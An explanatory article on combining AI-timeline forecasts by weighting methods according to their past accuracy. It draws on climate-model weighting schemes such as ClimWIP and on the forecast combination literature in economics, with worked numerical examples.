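# Weighting AI forecasting methods by their past accuracy

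## What does it mean to weight AI forecasting methods by their past accuracy?

Weighting forecasting methods by their past accuracy means combining their forecasts so that a method with a better record counts for more. Some climate scientists combine climate models this way. Forecasters of artificial intelligence (AI) have a similar need because several methods now produce different dates or probabilities for the same milestones, and anyone who plans around these forecasts has to settle on one view.

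Different methods can give different dates even when the same group applies them. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, November 2026) estimates when AI will reach a milestone called the Superhuman AI Researcher. This is roughly the point at which a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the world's best human researchers without AI. Extrapolating recent progress gave July or September 2027, depending on how the group treated uncertainty in the inputs. Extending the trend in how much technical staff say AI speeds them up gave mid-2028. A larger simulation, restricted to runs that matched a recent estimate of AI's present contribution to research, gave February 2027. All these dates assume that nobody deliberately slows development.

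Forecasts of when general AI will arrive differ by decades between groups. In 2026, the median forecast for the first general AI system on Metaculus, a website where people post forecasts, was November 2030. The Forecasting Research Institute reported a median of 2050 from its panel of AI experts in *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), assuming that artificial general intelligence (AGI, roughly AI that matches people across most intellectual work) arrives before 2100.

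A plan can depend on which date the planner believes. Shah, Irpan and colleagues (2025) set out a safety research programme for Google DeepMind in *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*. They thought it plausible that developers would build powerful AI by 2030, so they concentrated on safeguards that fit current training methods and that developers could add quickly. They noted that other approaches might offer stronger theoretical guarantees but might not be ready in time. Someone who trusted the 2050 date could reasonably put more effort into those slower approaches.

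### Four families of method

Most quantitative forecasts of AI belong to one of four families, which Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, describe in a review for the research organisation RAND. (Language models drafted most of that review and the human authors checked and revised it.)

Trend extrapolation takes a series of past measurements, such as benchmark scores or the computation used to train leading models, and continues the curve. It predicts either the level on a future date or the date at which the curve crosses a threshold. One much-used series comes from METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, and tracks their time horizons. A system's time horizon is the length of task it completes with a given success rate, measured by how long a skilled person needs for the task. In *I underestimated AI capabilities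 (again)*, Cotra (2026) explains how she used the series in January 2026. The best measured model then had a horizon of about five hours at 50 percent success, and horizons had doubled a little less than twice a year since 2019. Two full doublings would turn five hours into 20, so the trend implied somewhat less than 20 hours by the end of 2026.

A compute-based model combines an estimate of how much computation a milestone needs with an estimate of when somebody will be able to afford it, and produces a probability distribution over dates. The most influential example is Biological Anchors, which Cotra published in 2020. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI trends, examined the model's components in a 2023 review. To estimate the computation needed, Cotra used biological reference points, including the computation a human brain performs over a lifetime and the computation evolution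 performed to produce that brain. The resulting requirements run from about 10^24 to about 10^52 operations. To estimate when that much computation would be affordable, she projected the efficiency of algorithms, the cost of hardware and developers' willingness to spend. She weighted the reference points by judgement and arrived at a median of 2052, with a 10 percent chance by 2031.

Expert surveys ask people who know the field for their opinions and report a median and a spread. For example, in April and May 2026, the median expert on the institute's Longitudinal Expert AI Panel gave an 80 percent chance that most panellists would agree, before 2100, that AGI exists. Assuming that happens, the median expert gave a 25 percent chance that it happens by 2039 and a 75 percent chance that it happens by 2065. Survey answers are sensitive to wording. Sarma and colleagues cite a 2023 survey of AI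 researchers whose median forecast was 2047 for "high-level machine intelligence" and 2116 for the full automation of labour, although the two milestones sound alike.

Forecasting platforms and prediction markets collect judgements from anyone who wants to take part, and they update continuously. On Metaculus, a forecasting platform with no trading, users enter probabilities or date ranges, and the site pools these forecasts and scores users once the answer is known. On a prediction market, people trade shares that pay a fixed sum, usually a dollar, if an event happens, and the price serves as the probability. In Polymarket's *What will Anthropic's IPO valuation be?*, for example, traders could buy "yes" on a value between $1.5 trillion and $1.75 trillion for 68.3 cents, or "no" for 37.3 cents. Buying "no" at 37.3 cents is equivalent to selling "yes" at 62.7 cents, and the site displayed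 the midpoint of the two "yes" prices, 65.5 percent. Markets suit distant milestones poorly because a trader's money stays locked up until the question closes.

Many published forecasts mix these families. Cotra did so when she raised her extrapolated figure to a median of 24 hours, because recent doublings might have been faster than the long-run trend. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) mixes them further. It forecasts the arrival of the Automated Coder, an AI so capable that a leading company would rather dismiss its human programmers than give up AI for coding. The simplest model in the paper needs three numbers. Kokotajlo estimated the first, the current speed-up from AI, by weighing a survey of Anthropic's staff, whose average answer was 4 times, against a METR experiment with much lower results. He settled on 2 times. He then assumed that the gain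 over unaided work (the speed-up minus 1) doubles every five months and that the milestone corresponds to a speed-up of 20. The gain must therefore grow from 1 to 19, which takes about four and a quarter doublings, or 21 months. This is a trend extrapolation, but it also relies on a survey and a good deal of personal judgement, so the success or failure of such a forecast is hard to attribute to any one family.

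### From a record to a set of weights

A record consists of resolved forecasting questions, meaning those whose answers are now known. Metaculus once asked whether OpenAI would claim, within 30 days of releasing its model GPT-5, that the model was AGI. The answer was no, so the site could score every forecast on it. The 2050 forecast for AGI has no score yet.

Two scoring rules are standard. The Brier score is the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome (1 if the event happened, 0 if not), averaged over questions. Lower is better, and a forecaster who always answers 50 percent scores 0.25. The log score is the logarithm of the probability the forecast gave to what happened, and higher is better. Always answering 50 percent scores −0.69 with natural logarithms, and a perfect forecast scores 0.

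The Brier score and the log score both reward honesty. Suppose a forecaster believes an event has probability q but states p. Her expected Brier score is (p − q)² + q(1 − q), which is lowest, and therefore best, when p equals q. The two rules differ in how heavily they penalize confident mistakes. If an event happens after a forecaster gave it a 1 percent chance, the Brier penalty is 0.98, close to its maximum of 1. The log score is −4.6 and has no lower limit. At 0.1 percent it would be −6.9.

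Take an invented case in which a trend extrapolation and an expert survey have each forecast three yes/no questions about AI.

| | Outcome | Trend extrapolation | Expert survey |
|---|---|---|---|
| Question 1 | yes | 0.8 | 0.6 |
| Question 2 | no | 0.3 | 0.4 |
| Question 3 | yes | 0.9 | 0.5 |
| Brier score | | 0.047 | 0.190 |
| Average log score | | −0.23 | −0.57 |

The squared errors of the trend extrapolation are 0.04, 0.09 and 0.01, which average to a Brier score of 0.047. Those of the survey are 0.16, 0.16 and 0.25, which average to 0.19. A simple rule makes each method's weight proportional to one divided by its Brier score. That gives 21.4 for the trend extrapolation and 5.3 for the survey. Scaled to add up to one, the weights are 0.80 and 0.20.

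For a fourth question, the trend extrapolation gives a probability of 0.7 and the survey gives 0.2. The usual way to combine them is a linear pool, a weighted average of the probabilities: 0.80 × 0.7 + 0.20 × 0.2 = 0.60. Equal weighting, regardless of past accuracy, gives 0.45.

No particular rule is required. Someone who prefers the log score can multiply together the probabilities that each method gave to the actual outcomes. The trend extrapolation gets 0.8 × 0.7 × 0.9 = 0.504 and the survey gets 0.6 × 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.18, so the weights become 0.74 and 0.26, and the pooled forecast becomes 0.57. Bayes' theorem gives the same weights if one starts with even odds on which of the two methods is the right one.

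AI forecasters already use weighted pools, but they base the weights on opinion. For its 2023 review, Epoch AI asked its staff how likely each model's assumptions and method were to be essentially accurate. Biological Anchors received a weight of 0.50, and four other models shared the rest. The pooled chance of transformative or general AI by 2050 was 27 percent, compared with 47 percent for Biological Anchors alone and about 20 percent for a plain average of the five. Staff members differed widely, with one giving Biological Anchors 0.42 and another 0.83. Epoch AI warned that the pooled dates were sensitive to the weights, and even more so to the pooling formula. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* forecasts the Automated Coder in a similar way, using three methods based on time horizons, programmers' speed-up and company revenue. Each author chose weights for the methods, and the model mixed the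 results.

Weighting can only settle disagreements between forecasts that answer the same question. The panel's definition of AGI requires AI to outperform a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90 percent of tasks in every non-physical occupation, for no more than five times the cost of human labour. 80,000 Hours' *Shrinking AGI timelines* criticises the definition on Metaculus as too strict, because it includes general robotic abilities, and too loose, because it leaves out the ability to carry through long projects. Some of the gap between 2030 and 2050 therefore comes from the two groups forecasting different events, and combining the two dates would not produce a forecast of either event.

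### The argument over short records

Supporters of performance-based weighting can argue that equal weighting is also a choice of weights, one that treats the best and worst records as equally informative. That is hard to defend once the scores are known. Staff opinion is a poor substitute because readers can't check it, whereas anyone can recompute a weight from a published record. People already compare records informally. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared the predictions of AI researchers, company heads and superforecasters (people selected for high accuracy in earlier forecasting tournaments) with 18 months of events to see whose looked best. If readers will trust some forecasters more after such a comparison, an explicit rule at least lets them see how much more weight those forecasters get.

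The argument against weighting by past accuracy is that a short record can mislead more than it informs. An estimated weight reflects both the real difference between two methods and chance in which questions happened to resolve. When chance has the larger effect, an equal average does better because it doesn't require estimating weights. Sarma and colleagues' review considers how to weight AI researchers, who know the technology, against superforecasters, who know how to forecast, and finds "no empirical basis for weighting them".

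Both sides can accept the arithmetic above, but they disagree about how large the true differences in skill are compared with the noise in the scores. One compromise is shrinkage, which moves the estimated weights part of the way back towards equality. If the weights of 0.80 and 0.20 move three-quarters of the way back, they become about 0.58 and 0.42, and the pooled forecast falls from 0.60 to 0.49. How far to shrink also depends on the unknown size of the skill differences relative to the noise.

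Three difficulties make it hard to answer confidently for AI. The first is the small number of outcomes. If question 3 in the invented case had resolved "no", that one outcome would have raised the trend extrapolation's Brier score to 0.31, reduced its weight to 0.38, and lowered the pooled forecast for the fourth question from 0.60 to 0.39. The AI record is longer than three questions, but it includes no outcome for AGI itself, which has not arrived. The questions that do resolve also tend to resolve together, since one strong new model can settle several of them in a week.

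Luck also affects measured accuracy. A method that correctly gives events a 90 percent chance will still look wrong one time in ten. Luck matters most when comparing good forecasters, because the gaps between them are small. In *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, Wilson (2026) reports that ten professional forecasters beat a team of the ten best AI forecasting programs by 0.26 points per question in a contest on Metaculus. If the two teams were equally skilled, chance would produce a gap at least that large about 94 percent of the time, but a rule that mechanically weights forecasters by past score would still give the professionals more weight.

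A method's skill may also not transfer from the questions on which it was measured to other questions. Questions that resolve soon enough to build a record are mostly short-term and precisely worded, such as whether a model will pass a given benchmark score by the end of the year, whereas planners want forecasts of loosely defined events years ahead. Alexander (2026) writes in *The AI Forecasting Agenda* that AI forecasting systems now match the best people on traditional questions, but that researchers still need to learn how that success declines on unfamiliar kinds, such as conditional questions about how one event would change the chances of another. Skill may also fail to survive a regime change, a change in the process behind the data. Lifland and colleagues describe a recent METR estimate that AI progress at Anthropic is running at about twice its historical rate, and that AI itself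 accounts for most of the increase. A method that earned its record while people did nearly all the research may be less reliable when they no longer do.

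## How do climate scientists weight their models, and does it help?

Climate science offers a close precedent for weighting AI forecasting methods by past accuracy. Research centres run dozens of climate models that disagree about how much the planet will warm, and planners can't wait until 2100 to see which was right. For years most scientists took a plain average of the models. Many now weight them unequally, which has brought modest gains in some tests and done worse than a plain average in others.

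A climate model is a computer simulation of the atmosphere, oceans, land and ice. Given a scenario of future emissions, it produces a projection, an estimate of how the climate would change. Weather forecasters can compare thousands of old forecasts with the weather that followed, but climate modellers can check only a few old projections of changes over many decades. They mostly judge a model by how well it simulates the recent past. This is a weaker test than a record of resolved questions, because the modellers already knew the observations when they built and adjusted the model.

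### Why every model had one vote

Most climate projections come from the Coupled Model Intercomparison Project (CMIP), in which centres around the world run the same experiments. Scientists traditionally gave every model the same weight, a practice some call model democracy. Knutti, Sedláček and colleagues (2017), in *A climate model projection weighting scheme accounting for performance and interdependence*, list three arguments for it. First, scientists had not agreed how much a model's fit to, say, present rainfall should affect trust in its projection for 2100. Second, relying on a few favoured models could produce a biased or overconfident result. Third, some people thought it politically improper for an international assessment to drop anyone's model.

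Equal averaging also has a mathematical advantage, which Weigel (2011), in *Multimodels on seasonal and multidecadal time-scales*, sets out. Call the models' forecasts m_i, their average M and the outcome x. Then

(M − x)² = average of (m_i − x)² − average of (m_i − M)²

The squared error of the models' mean projection equals their average squared error minus the variance of their projections. If two models project 2°C and 5°C of warming and the outcome is 3°C, their squared errors are 1 and 4, which average 2.5. Their mean projection, 3.5°C, has a squared error of 0.25. A single model sometimes beats the mean, but usually nobody can tell in advance which one will.

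The identity doesn't show that equal weights are best. Knutti and colleagues point out that equal weighting, or "model democracy", assumes the models are independent, equally plausible and scattered around the truth, and that their range represents the real uncertainty. They think none of these assumptions is strictly true. Many models share ideas or large blocks of code, so equal weighting counts a popular component several times. Some models also simulate the present climate much worse than others.

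Differences in quality between models became harder to ignore with the latest round, CMIP6. Climate sensitivity is the eventual warming from a doubling of carbon dioxide in the air. Schmidt and Hausfather's *Hot models and assessed warming* reports that about 30 percent of CMIP6 models have a sensitivity above 4.7°C, the top of the previous range. These "hot models" raised the average. Skeptical Science's *Comparing climate models with observations* reports that the CMIP6 average warmed about 25 percent faster than the real planet over the past 55 years.

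The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that assesses climate research, responded with its own warming projections that gave the hot models less influence. In *Climate simulations*, Hausfather and colleagues (2022) urged other researchers to follow the IPCC in considering how well each model matches other evidence.

### How ClimWIP computes a weight

One prominent scheme is ClimWIP (Climate model Weighting by Independence and Performance), whose formula Knutti and colleagues published in 2017. It gives less weight to models that fit the observations badly or largely duplicate another model.

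The calculation starts with D_i, the distance between model i and the observations. Scientists choose several measures that bear on the projection, such as the pattern of average temperature or the recent trend in sea ice. For a map of temperature, they square the difference between model and observation at every point, average the squares and take the square root. They divide each measure's distance by the median distance across all the models, so that temperature and sea ice are on a common scale, and add up the results. S_ij is the distance between model i and model j, which they compute the same way. The weight is then

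w_i ∝ exp(−(D_i/σ_D)²) / (1 + Σ_{j≠i} exp(−(S_ij/σ_S)²))

and the last step is to scale all the weights so that they add up to one.

The numerator measures performance. It equals 1 for a model that matches the observations exactly, 0.37 for a model at a distance of σ_D from them, and 0.02 at twice that distance. A small σ_D concentrates the weight on a few models, and a very large one removes the effect of performance.

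The denominator counts roughly how many times the same model appears. It is about 1 for a model with no near neighbours and 2 for a model with one exact copy, so each of the two copies gets half the weight and the pair counts once. The constant σ_S sets how close two models must be to count as copies.

In an invented case with three models, A and B are near-copies that project 5.0°C and 4.8°C of warming, and C is a separate model that projects 3.0°C. A and B fit the observations slightly better, each at a distance of 0.4 from them, compared with 0.5 for C. A and B are 0.1 apart, and each is 0.8 from C. Both σ_D and σ_S are 0.5.

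The performance term is exp(−0.64) = 0.53 for A and B, and exp(−1) = 0.37 for C. The denominator for A is 1 + 0.96 + 0.08 = 2.04, where 0.96 comes from its similarity to B and 0.08 from its similarity to C. B has the same denominator. The denominator for C is 1 + 0.08 + 0.08, which comes to 1.15 when the terms are added before rounding. Dividing each performance term by its denominator gives 0.26 for A and B and 0.32 for C, and scaling these produces the third row of the table.

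| | A | B | C | Combined warming |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal weights | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 4.27°C |
| Performance only, σ_D = 0.5 | 0.37 | 0.37 | 0.26 | 4.41°C |
| Full formula, σ_D = 0.5 | 0.31 | 0.31 | 0.38 | 4.18°C |
| Full formula, σ_D = 0.2 | 0.46 | 0.46 | 0.09 | 4.74°C |

Weighting by performance alone raises the combined projection, because A and B fit slightly better than C and there are two of them. Adding the correction for copies brings it below the equal-weight average. The choice of σ_D can matter more than the observations, since the smaller σ_D leaves C with almost no weight for the same slight difference in fit.

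Among real models, too, duplication can offset quality. In *Skill and independence weighting for multi-model assessments*, Sanderson, Wehner and Knutti (2017) used a closely related formula to compute weights for the Fourth National Climate Assessment in the United States. A German model, MPI-ESM-P, had one of the highest skill weights, 1.54, but its two close relatives cut its overall weight to 0.56. A Russian model, inmcm4, had a skill weight of only 1.13 but hardly any duplication, so its overall weight was 1.08.

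### Setting the constants with a perfect-model test

Since nobody has observations from 2100, scientists choose σ_D with a perfect-model test, in which one model stands in for the real world. They treat its simulation of the past as the observations, weight the other models by their fit to it, and use the weighted set to predict its future. They can then check the prediction against the future that the model has already simulated. They repeat this with each model in turn as the truth, and with many values of σ_D.

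Knutti and colleagues ran the test for Arctic sea ice in September. The best estimates improved as σ_D shrank and the weighting became stronger, but the uncertainty ranges became too narrow. A range from the 5th to the 95th percentile should contain the truth about 90 percent of the time, and the ranges contained it less often than that once σ_D dropped below about 0.37. The team chose 0.37 because it gave the strongest weighting that kept the ranges wide enough.

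This test can be too easy if the model treated as the truth has a near-copy among the others, because the copy will match both its past and its future and make the weights look better than they are. When Knutti and colleagues kept only one model per institution, the test gave a σ_D of 0.57 and ranges about 20 percent wider. Sanderson and colleagues dealt with the problem by removing close relatives of each "true" model before testing.

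The test has less bearing on σ_S. Knutti and colleagues found that their results depended only weakly on the value of σ_S. Sanderson and colleagues set their equivalent constant using known model families. They wanted a model with no relatives to keep nearly its full weight, and each of n near-identical versions to get about 1/n.

A perfect-model test measures how well models predict other models. If all the models leave out the same process, the weights can pass the test and still fail in the real climate. Knutti and colleagues consider the test necessary but would put more trust in a true forecast, such as one weighted on data up to 1990 and scored against the climate of 2020. They say this is rarely possible because the early records are short and noisy, the signal needs longer to emerge from natural variation, modellers have already used the later data, and there is only one real outcome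 to score against.

### How much the projections changed

Weighting has the largest effect when some models are plainly wrong about the present. Some models simulated almost no Arctic sea ice in present-day Septembers, while others projected more ice in 2100 than satellites measure now. Under a moderate-emissions scenario, the unweighted range was too wide to support any conclusion. After weighting, Knutti and colleagues projected nearly ice-free Septembers by 2100, with a range from zero to about 4 million square kilometres.

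The changes are smaller for global temperature. Brunner and colleagues (2020, *Reduced Global Warming from CMIP6 Projections When Weighting Models by Performance and Independence*) applied ClimWIP to 33 CMIP6 models. They judged performance on five measures of surface temperature and sea-level air pressure, including the temperature trend. For temperature, they subtracted the global average before comparing each model's geographical pattern with the observed one, so a model didn't get less weight just for being a little too warm everywhere.

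Under a scenario of very high emissions, the equally weighted average of the models put warming between 1995–2014 and 2081–2100 at 4.1°C. Weighting the models by performance lowered the average to 3.7°C and made the range that should contain the outcome two-thirds of the time 13 percent narrower. Under low emissions, it lowered the average by only 0.1°C, to 1.0°C. The projections fell because several of the models that project the most warming also fitted the past poorly.

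Brunner and colleagues tested the method by using models from the previous generation, CMIP5, as stand-ins for the real world. Weighted projections were on average about 17 percent more skilful than unweighted ones. This is the best evidence that the 3.7°C figure improves on 4.1°C, but it comes from simulated worlds.

Sanderson and colleagues found an even smaller change in CMIP5. Weighting by skill lowered projected warming by the end of the century from 3.9°C to 3.7°C under high emissions. One reason is that the better models in that set also tended to have more near-copies, so an equal average already gave them extra weight. Correcting for copies removed much of the weight they gained for skill.

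### When equal weights did better

Seasonal forecasting allows a harder test, because there is a new outcome to check every year. Weigel examined about 40 years of hindcasts, which mimic real forecasts of past seasons, for June-to-August temperature. They came from two systems, one at the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts and one at the UK Met Office. At each location he looked for the weights that did best on a version of the log score.

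An equal average of the two systems beat either one alone, and weighting them using all 40 years of data did better still. But with less than 20 years of data, the weighted forecasts did worse than the equal average. Each location supplies one outcome per summer, so 20 years gave only 20 outcomes per location, which was barely enough to weight two systems.

The harm from bad weights can also exceed the benefit from good ones. Suppose two unbiased models make independent errors, with average squared errors of 1 and 2. An equal average has an expected squared error of 0.75. The best weights, two-thirds on the better model and one-third on the other, reduce this by 11 percent, to 0.67. Reversing those weights, by mistaking the worse model for the better one, gives 1.00, which is 33 percent worse than the equal average. Weigel, Knutti and colleagues (2010), in *Risks of model weighting in multi-model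 climate projections*, found the same imbalance with a more realistic pair of simulated climate models. The risk was greatest when natural variation was large, because variation makes it harder to tell which model is better.

In long-term projections, a model's skill may also not last. Reifen and Toumi (2009), in *Climate projections*, tested whether skill lasted in 17 models' simulations of the twentieth century. They ranked the models by their error in average temperature over one 20-year period, then measured the error of the best few over the next 20 years. They then moved both periods forward by a year and repeated the comparison, for the whole globe, Europe and Siberia.

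Choosing climate models for their past accuracy did not reliably improve forecasts. For global temperature, groups of models that Reifen and Toumi chose this way did worse on average than groups of the same size chosen at random. In Siberia, groups of the two to five most accurate models in the past did slightly better than the full set, but only in 62 percent of the test periods. For global temperature, an average of 62 percent of the top eight models dropped out of the top eight in the next period, compared with about 53 percent if the rankings had been pure chance.

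Reifen and Toumi suspect that different processes matter at different times. A model that simulates sea ice well may be most accurate in one period, and a model that captures El Niño, the periodic warming of the tropical Pacific, may be most accurate in another. But a century contains only five separate 20-year periods, so their many overlapping comparisons amount to few independent tests. They also tested only temperature, and they either kept the best few models or kept every model that came acceptably close to the observations, giving the rest no weight. Their result is strong evidence against selecting models on a single short record, but weaker evidence against mild weights based on several measures.

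Weigel reviewed further studies that compared models' fit to the present climate with their projections, and many of them found only a weak relation. He argues that this is unsurprising. A model may approximate clouds well in today's climate but badly in a warmer one, and processes that are minor now, such as the release of carbon from warming land and seas, may become important. In such cases, accuracy about the present doesn't show which models will be right later. AI forecasting faces a similar difficulty if AI begins to do most AI research.

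### Hot models and other variables

The argument over hot models is about whether a good reason to distrust a model on one quantity is also a reason to distrust it on others. The case for discounting them is clear in estimates of global temperature, because the evidence against them concerns warming itself. Using them without correction can also distort research on the effects of warming. Climate Foresight's *The “hot model” problem* gives the example of a study that projected a mass extinction of ocean species based on 18°C of warming by 2300.

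As Carbon Brief's *How climate scientists should handle hot models* explains, researchers who study local extremes or quantities such as rainfall couldn't easily copy the IPCC's solution. They need full simulations, and a corrected figure for global temperature doesn't supply those. Hausfather and colleagues suggested keeping only the models whose shorter-term response to rising carbon dioxide is plausible. This reproduces the IPCC's temperature projections and retains most of the CMIP6 models.

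It is less clear whether this filter improves projections of rainfall or drought. In *Regional Impacts Poorly Constrained by Climate Sensitivity*, Swaminathan and colleagues (2024) examined heavy rain, drought and fire weather across different regions, and in most cases found little or no relation between a model's climate sensitivity and the change it projected. They concluded that selecting models on sensitivity alone could discard realistic outcomes and understate the risks. Attempts to improve a model can also make it project more warming. BloombergQuint's *Why Are Some Climate Models Running Red Hot?* links the higher warming to more sophisticated treatment of ice, water and clouds.

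Sanderson and colleagues also found that weights based on 12 measures of North American climate made almost no difference to projected changes in average annual rainfall. When they based the weights on rainfall alone, the projections showed clearer drying along the west coast and clearer increases in rainfall in the north-east of the United States. They didn't establish that these projections were more accurate, and they warned that weights based on one variable depend more on the region used to compute them.

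In *Assessing sensitivities of climate model weighting to multiple methods, variables, and domains* (2023), Wootten, Massoud and colleagues show how far such choices can move a projection. They computed 48 sets of weights for the south-central United States from the same 26 global models, varying the weighting formula, the variable, the region and whether they used the original simulations or more detailed local versions. Weights based on rainfall in Louisiana produced a wetter and cooler projection for the south-central United States, while weights based on temperature in New Mexico produced a drier and warmer one. They did not test which projection was more accurate.

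### The case against going back to one vote

Knutti and colleagues accept most of these warnings, but they deny that equal weighting is safe. For some questions, they write, it is "meaningless to treat all models equally". A model with no Arctic sea ice today can't show when the ice will disappear, so giving it equal weight makes the projection worse. They also argue that researchers should ask which models are adequate for predicting a particular quantity, since no model is best at everything.

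Knutti and colleagues also answer the worry about irrelevant measures. A measure unrelated to the projection in effect assigns weights at random. With many models, random weights barely move the average, because errors in one direction tend to cancel errors in the other. This explains much of the apparent conflict with Weigel's work. His examples involve two models, where one wrong weight can dominate the result, whereas Knutti and colleagues had dozens. They acknowledge that their answer is weaker when a few models hold most of the weight.

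By 2026 the dispute had moved towards how to weight models. Grusdt, Perrette and Robinson (2026) write in *On combining climate models into weighted ensembles* that the need to account for performance and independence is widely accepted. They distinguish two approaches. Individual weighting, which includes ClimWIP, scores each model separately. Ensemble weighting searches for the set of weights that makes the models' combined projection best fit the observations.

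They compared individual and ensemble weighting on constructed data. One model was perfect in the Western Hemisphere and wrong in the Eastern, and a second was the reverse, so the best combination weighted them equally. They then added copies of one model. Without a separate correction for copies, individual weighting treated each copy as a new model, so with ten copies in the set, the other model would get one-eleventh of the weight. Ensemble weighting kept that model's weight near one-half, because a copy doesn't improve the combination's fit. ClimWIP needs its denominator to achieve something similar.

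Weighting an ensemble can also make a forecast look more certain than the evidence warrants, because averages vary less than the models that go into them. Grusdt and colleagues tested this with 38 CMIP6 models by drawing sets of weights before consulting any evidence about performance. The unweighted spread of the models was, on average, about 1.36 times as wide as the spread of these weighted averages. Averaging alone may therefore explain much of the narrowing seen after weighting, and Grusdt and colleagues recommend also reporting the range from weights drawn without performance evidence.

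### When weighting helped

Weighting worked best where scientists could explain why past fit should matter for the quantity they were projecting. Arctic sea ice is the clearest example. Models with a stronger ice feedback, in which melting exposes dark water that absorbs more heat, simulate faster ice loss in both the past and the future. Without such a link, past performance is a weak basis for weighting. ESMValTool's software guide, *Climate model Weighting by Independence and Performance (ClimWIP)*, warns that measures unrelated to the target will reduce the skill of the weighting and eventually make it useless.

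The weights also had to be moderate, because tuning them only to the past would have made them too strong. Sanderson and colleagues measured σ_D in units of the distance between the best model and the observations, with smaller values giving stronger weights. A value of 0.4 fit the past climate best. In perfect-model tests of the future, the best value was about 0.7, which reduced errors in projected temperature and rainfall by 9 to 10 percent compared with no skill weighting. Below about 0.8, the truth began to fall outside the projected range too often, so they used 0.8 for the national assessment.

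Very strong weighting was also unstable. Projected global warming fell to 3.45°C at a setting of 0.4, but at 0.1 two models held 90 percent of the weight and the projection rose to 4.1°C, above the original 3.9°C. Weighting this aggressively made projections less accurate in the perfect-model tests. Knutti and colleagues therefore advise researchers to publish unweighted results beside weighted ones, and to treat large differences in results between reasonable weighting choices as a sign that the weights are too strong.

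Finally, the successful tests used many models. ESMValTool's guide recommends more than 20, because a smaller set gives too rough a distribution for the perfect-model test to calibrate σ_D. AI forecasting has only four broad families of method, and they often borrow data and assumptions from one another. This makes it more like Weigel's pair of seasonal forecasting systems, where estimating a reliable weight took more than 20 years of outcomes.

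## How do other fields turn a record into weights, and how much record do they need?

Economists, statisticians, computer scientists and risk analysts also weight forecasts by past accuracy. They may need anywhere from about ten outcomes to well over a hundred, depending on the weighting rule and the forecasters. Much of that range comes from how unequal the forecasters are in accuracy, because a short record is enough to identify a very bad forecaster but not to rank several good ones.

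### Economics: the best weights and why they often lose

The standard rule in economics dates from 1969, when John Bates and Clive Granger combined two sets of forecasts of airline passenger numbers in *The Combination of Forecasts* (1969, republished 2010). The rule uses the past errors of each forecast. From these, an economist estimates the typical size of each forecast's errors, σ1 and σ2 (their standard deviations), and the correlation ρ between them. The correlation is high when the two forecasts tend to miss in the same direction at the same time. If neither forecast is biased, a combination with weight w on the first has an expected squared error of

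w²σ1² + (1 − w)²σ2² + 2w(1 − w)ρσ1σ2

and the weight that makes this smallest is

w = (σ2² − ρσ1σ2) / (σ1² + σ2² − 2ρσ1σ2)

The table applies the formula to two forecasts whose typical errors are 1 and 1.2.

| Correlation of errors | Weight on first | Weight on second | Squared error, best weights | Squared error, equal weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.59 | 0.41 | 0.59 | 0.61 |
| 0.8 | 0.92 | 0.08 | 1.00 | 1.09 |
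| 0.9 | 1.29 | −0.29 | 0.98 | 1.15 |

The weight in the last row is negative because the two forecasts' errors are so closely correlated. The second forecast tends to miss in the same direction as the first, but by more. If it is higher than the first, both are probably too high, so the formula subtracts part of it. *The forecast combination puzzle* (Claeskens, Magnus and colleagues) shows that a weight falls outside the range from 0 to 1 once the correlation exceeds the ratio of the smaller typical error to the larger. That ratio is 0.83 here.

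Extreme weights do harm when the estimated correlation is wrong. If the true correlation is 0.7 but is estimated at 0.9 from a short record, the weights of 1.29 and −0.29 produce a squared error of 1.15, compared with 1.03 for an equal average. Bates and Granger therefore also proposed ignoring the correlation and making each weight proportional to one divided by the forecast's past squared error. The invented example of the trend extrapolation and the expert survey uses the same rule, with the Brier score as the squared error. According to *Forecast combinations* (2022), a review of more than 50 years of research, this simpler rule did better in large comparisons than rules that accounted for correlation.

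Even the simpler rule is often less accurate than an equal average. Stock and Watson (2004), in *Combination Forecasts of Output Growth in a Seven-Country Data Set*, combined forecasts of economic growth from up to 73 predictors per country, using data from 1959 to 1999. The most successful combinations, including the equal average, responded least to recent performance. They named this repeated finding the forecast combination puzzle.

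Smith and Wallis (2009), in *A Simple Explanation of the Forecast Combination Puzzle*, attributed it to error in estimating the weights from limited data. Claeskens and colleagues worked out how much this error costs. In the simplest case, where the error in the weight is unrelated to the forecasts, it adds the following amount to the expected squared error of the combination:

(variance of the estimated weight) × (variance of the difference between the two forecasts)

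In the first row of the table, the best weights improve on equal weights by 0.02, and the variance of the difference is 1² + 1.2² = 2.44. The estimated weight therefore loses its advantage once its standard error exceeds √(0.02/2.44), or about 0.09. When the best weight is 0.59, an estimate that typically falls between 0.50 and 0.68 is no better than assuming 0.50.

*Combining Forecasts* (Elliott and Liao, 2025) gives a rule of thumb that, under ideal conditions, estimating weights for m forecasts from T past outcomes raises the squared error by a proportion of about (m − 1)/T. In the first row of the table, the possible gain is 3.4 percent, so two forecasts need about 30 outcomes to break even. With a correlation of 0.8, the possible gain is 9 percent and 11 outcomes are enough, because chance affects both forecasts in much the same way, which makes a real difference between them easier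 to see.

In practice, forecasters whose errors are highly correlated also tend to be about equally accurate, so weighting them differently gains little. Elliott and Liao compared equal and estimated weights on forecasts of American economic growth from the Survey of Professional Forecasters, which began in 1968. They used 6,648 groups of three forecasters who had all predicted more than 40 of the same quarters. On data not used to set the weights, the equal average did better in about half the groups.

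Elliott and Liao also simulated many groups of equally accurate forecasters with varying positive correlations. In the great majority, even the best possible weights would have improved on an equal average by less than 5 percent. With seven forecasters, 100 outcomes were too few to make estimating the weights worthwhile in nearly all cases, and 200 were too few in 90 percent of cases. By the same formula, if the best weights for the four families of AI forecasting method offered a possible gain of 5 percent, estimating them would take 60 independent outcomes just to break even with an equal average.

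Some comparisons have favoured unequal weights. In *The Combination of Forecasts*, Winkler and Makridakis (1983) tested five ways of estimating weights and found two that beat the simple average. Timmermann, Genre and colleagues found that few schemes beat the average for growth and unemployment in the European Central Bank's survey of forecasters, but they found stronger evidence of improvement for inflation. Elliott and Liao found that weighting helps most when some forecasts nearly duplicate one another. In their most extreme cases, the best weights amounted to dropping some forecasts and averaging the rest.

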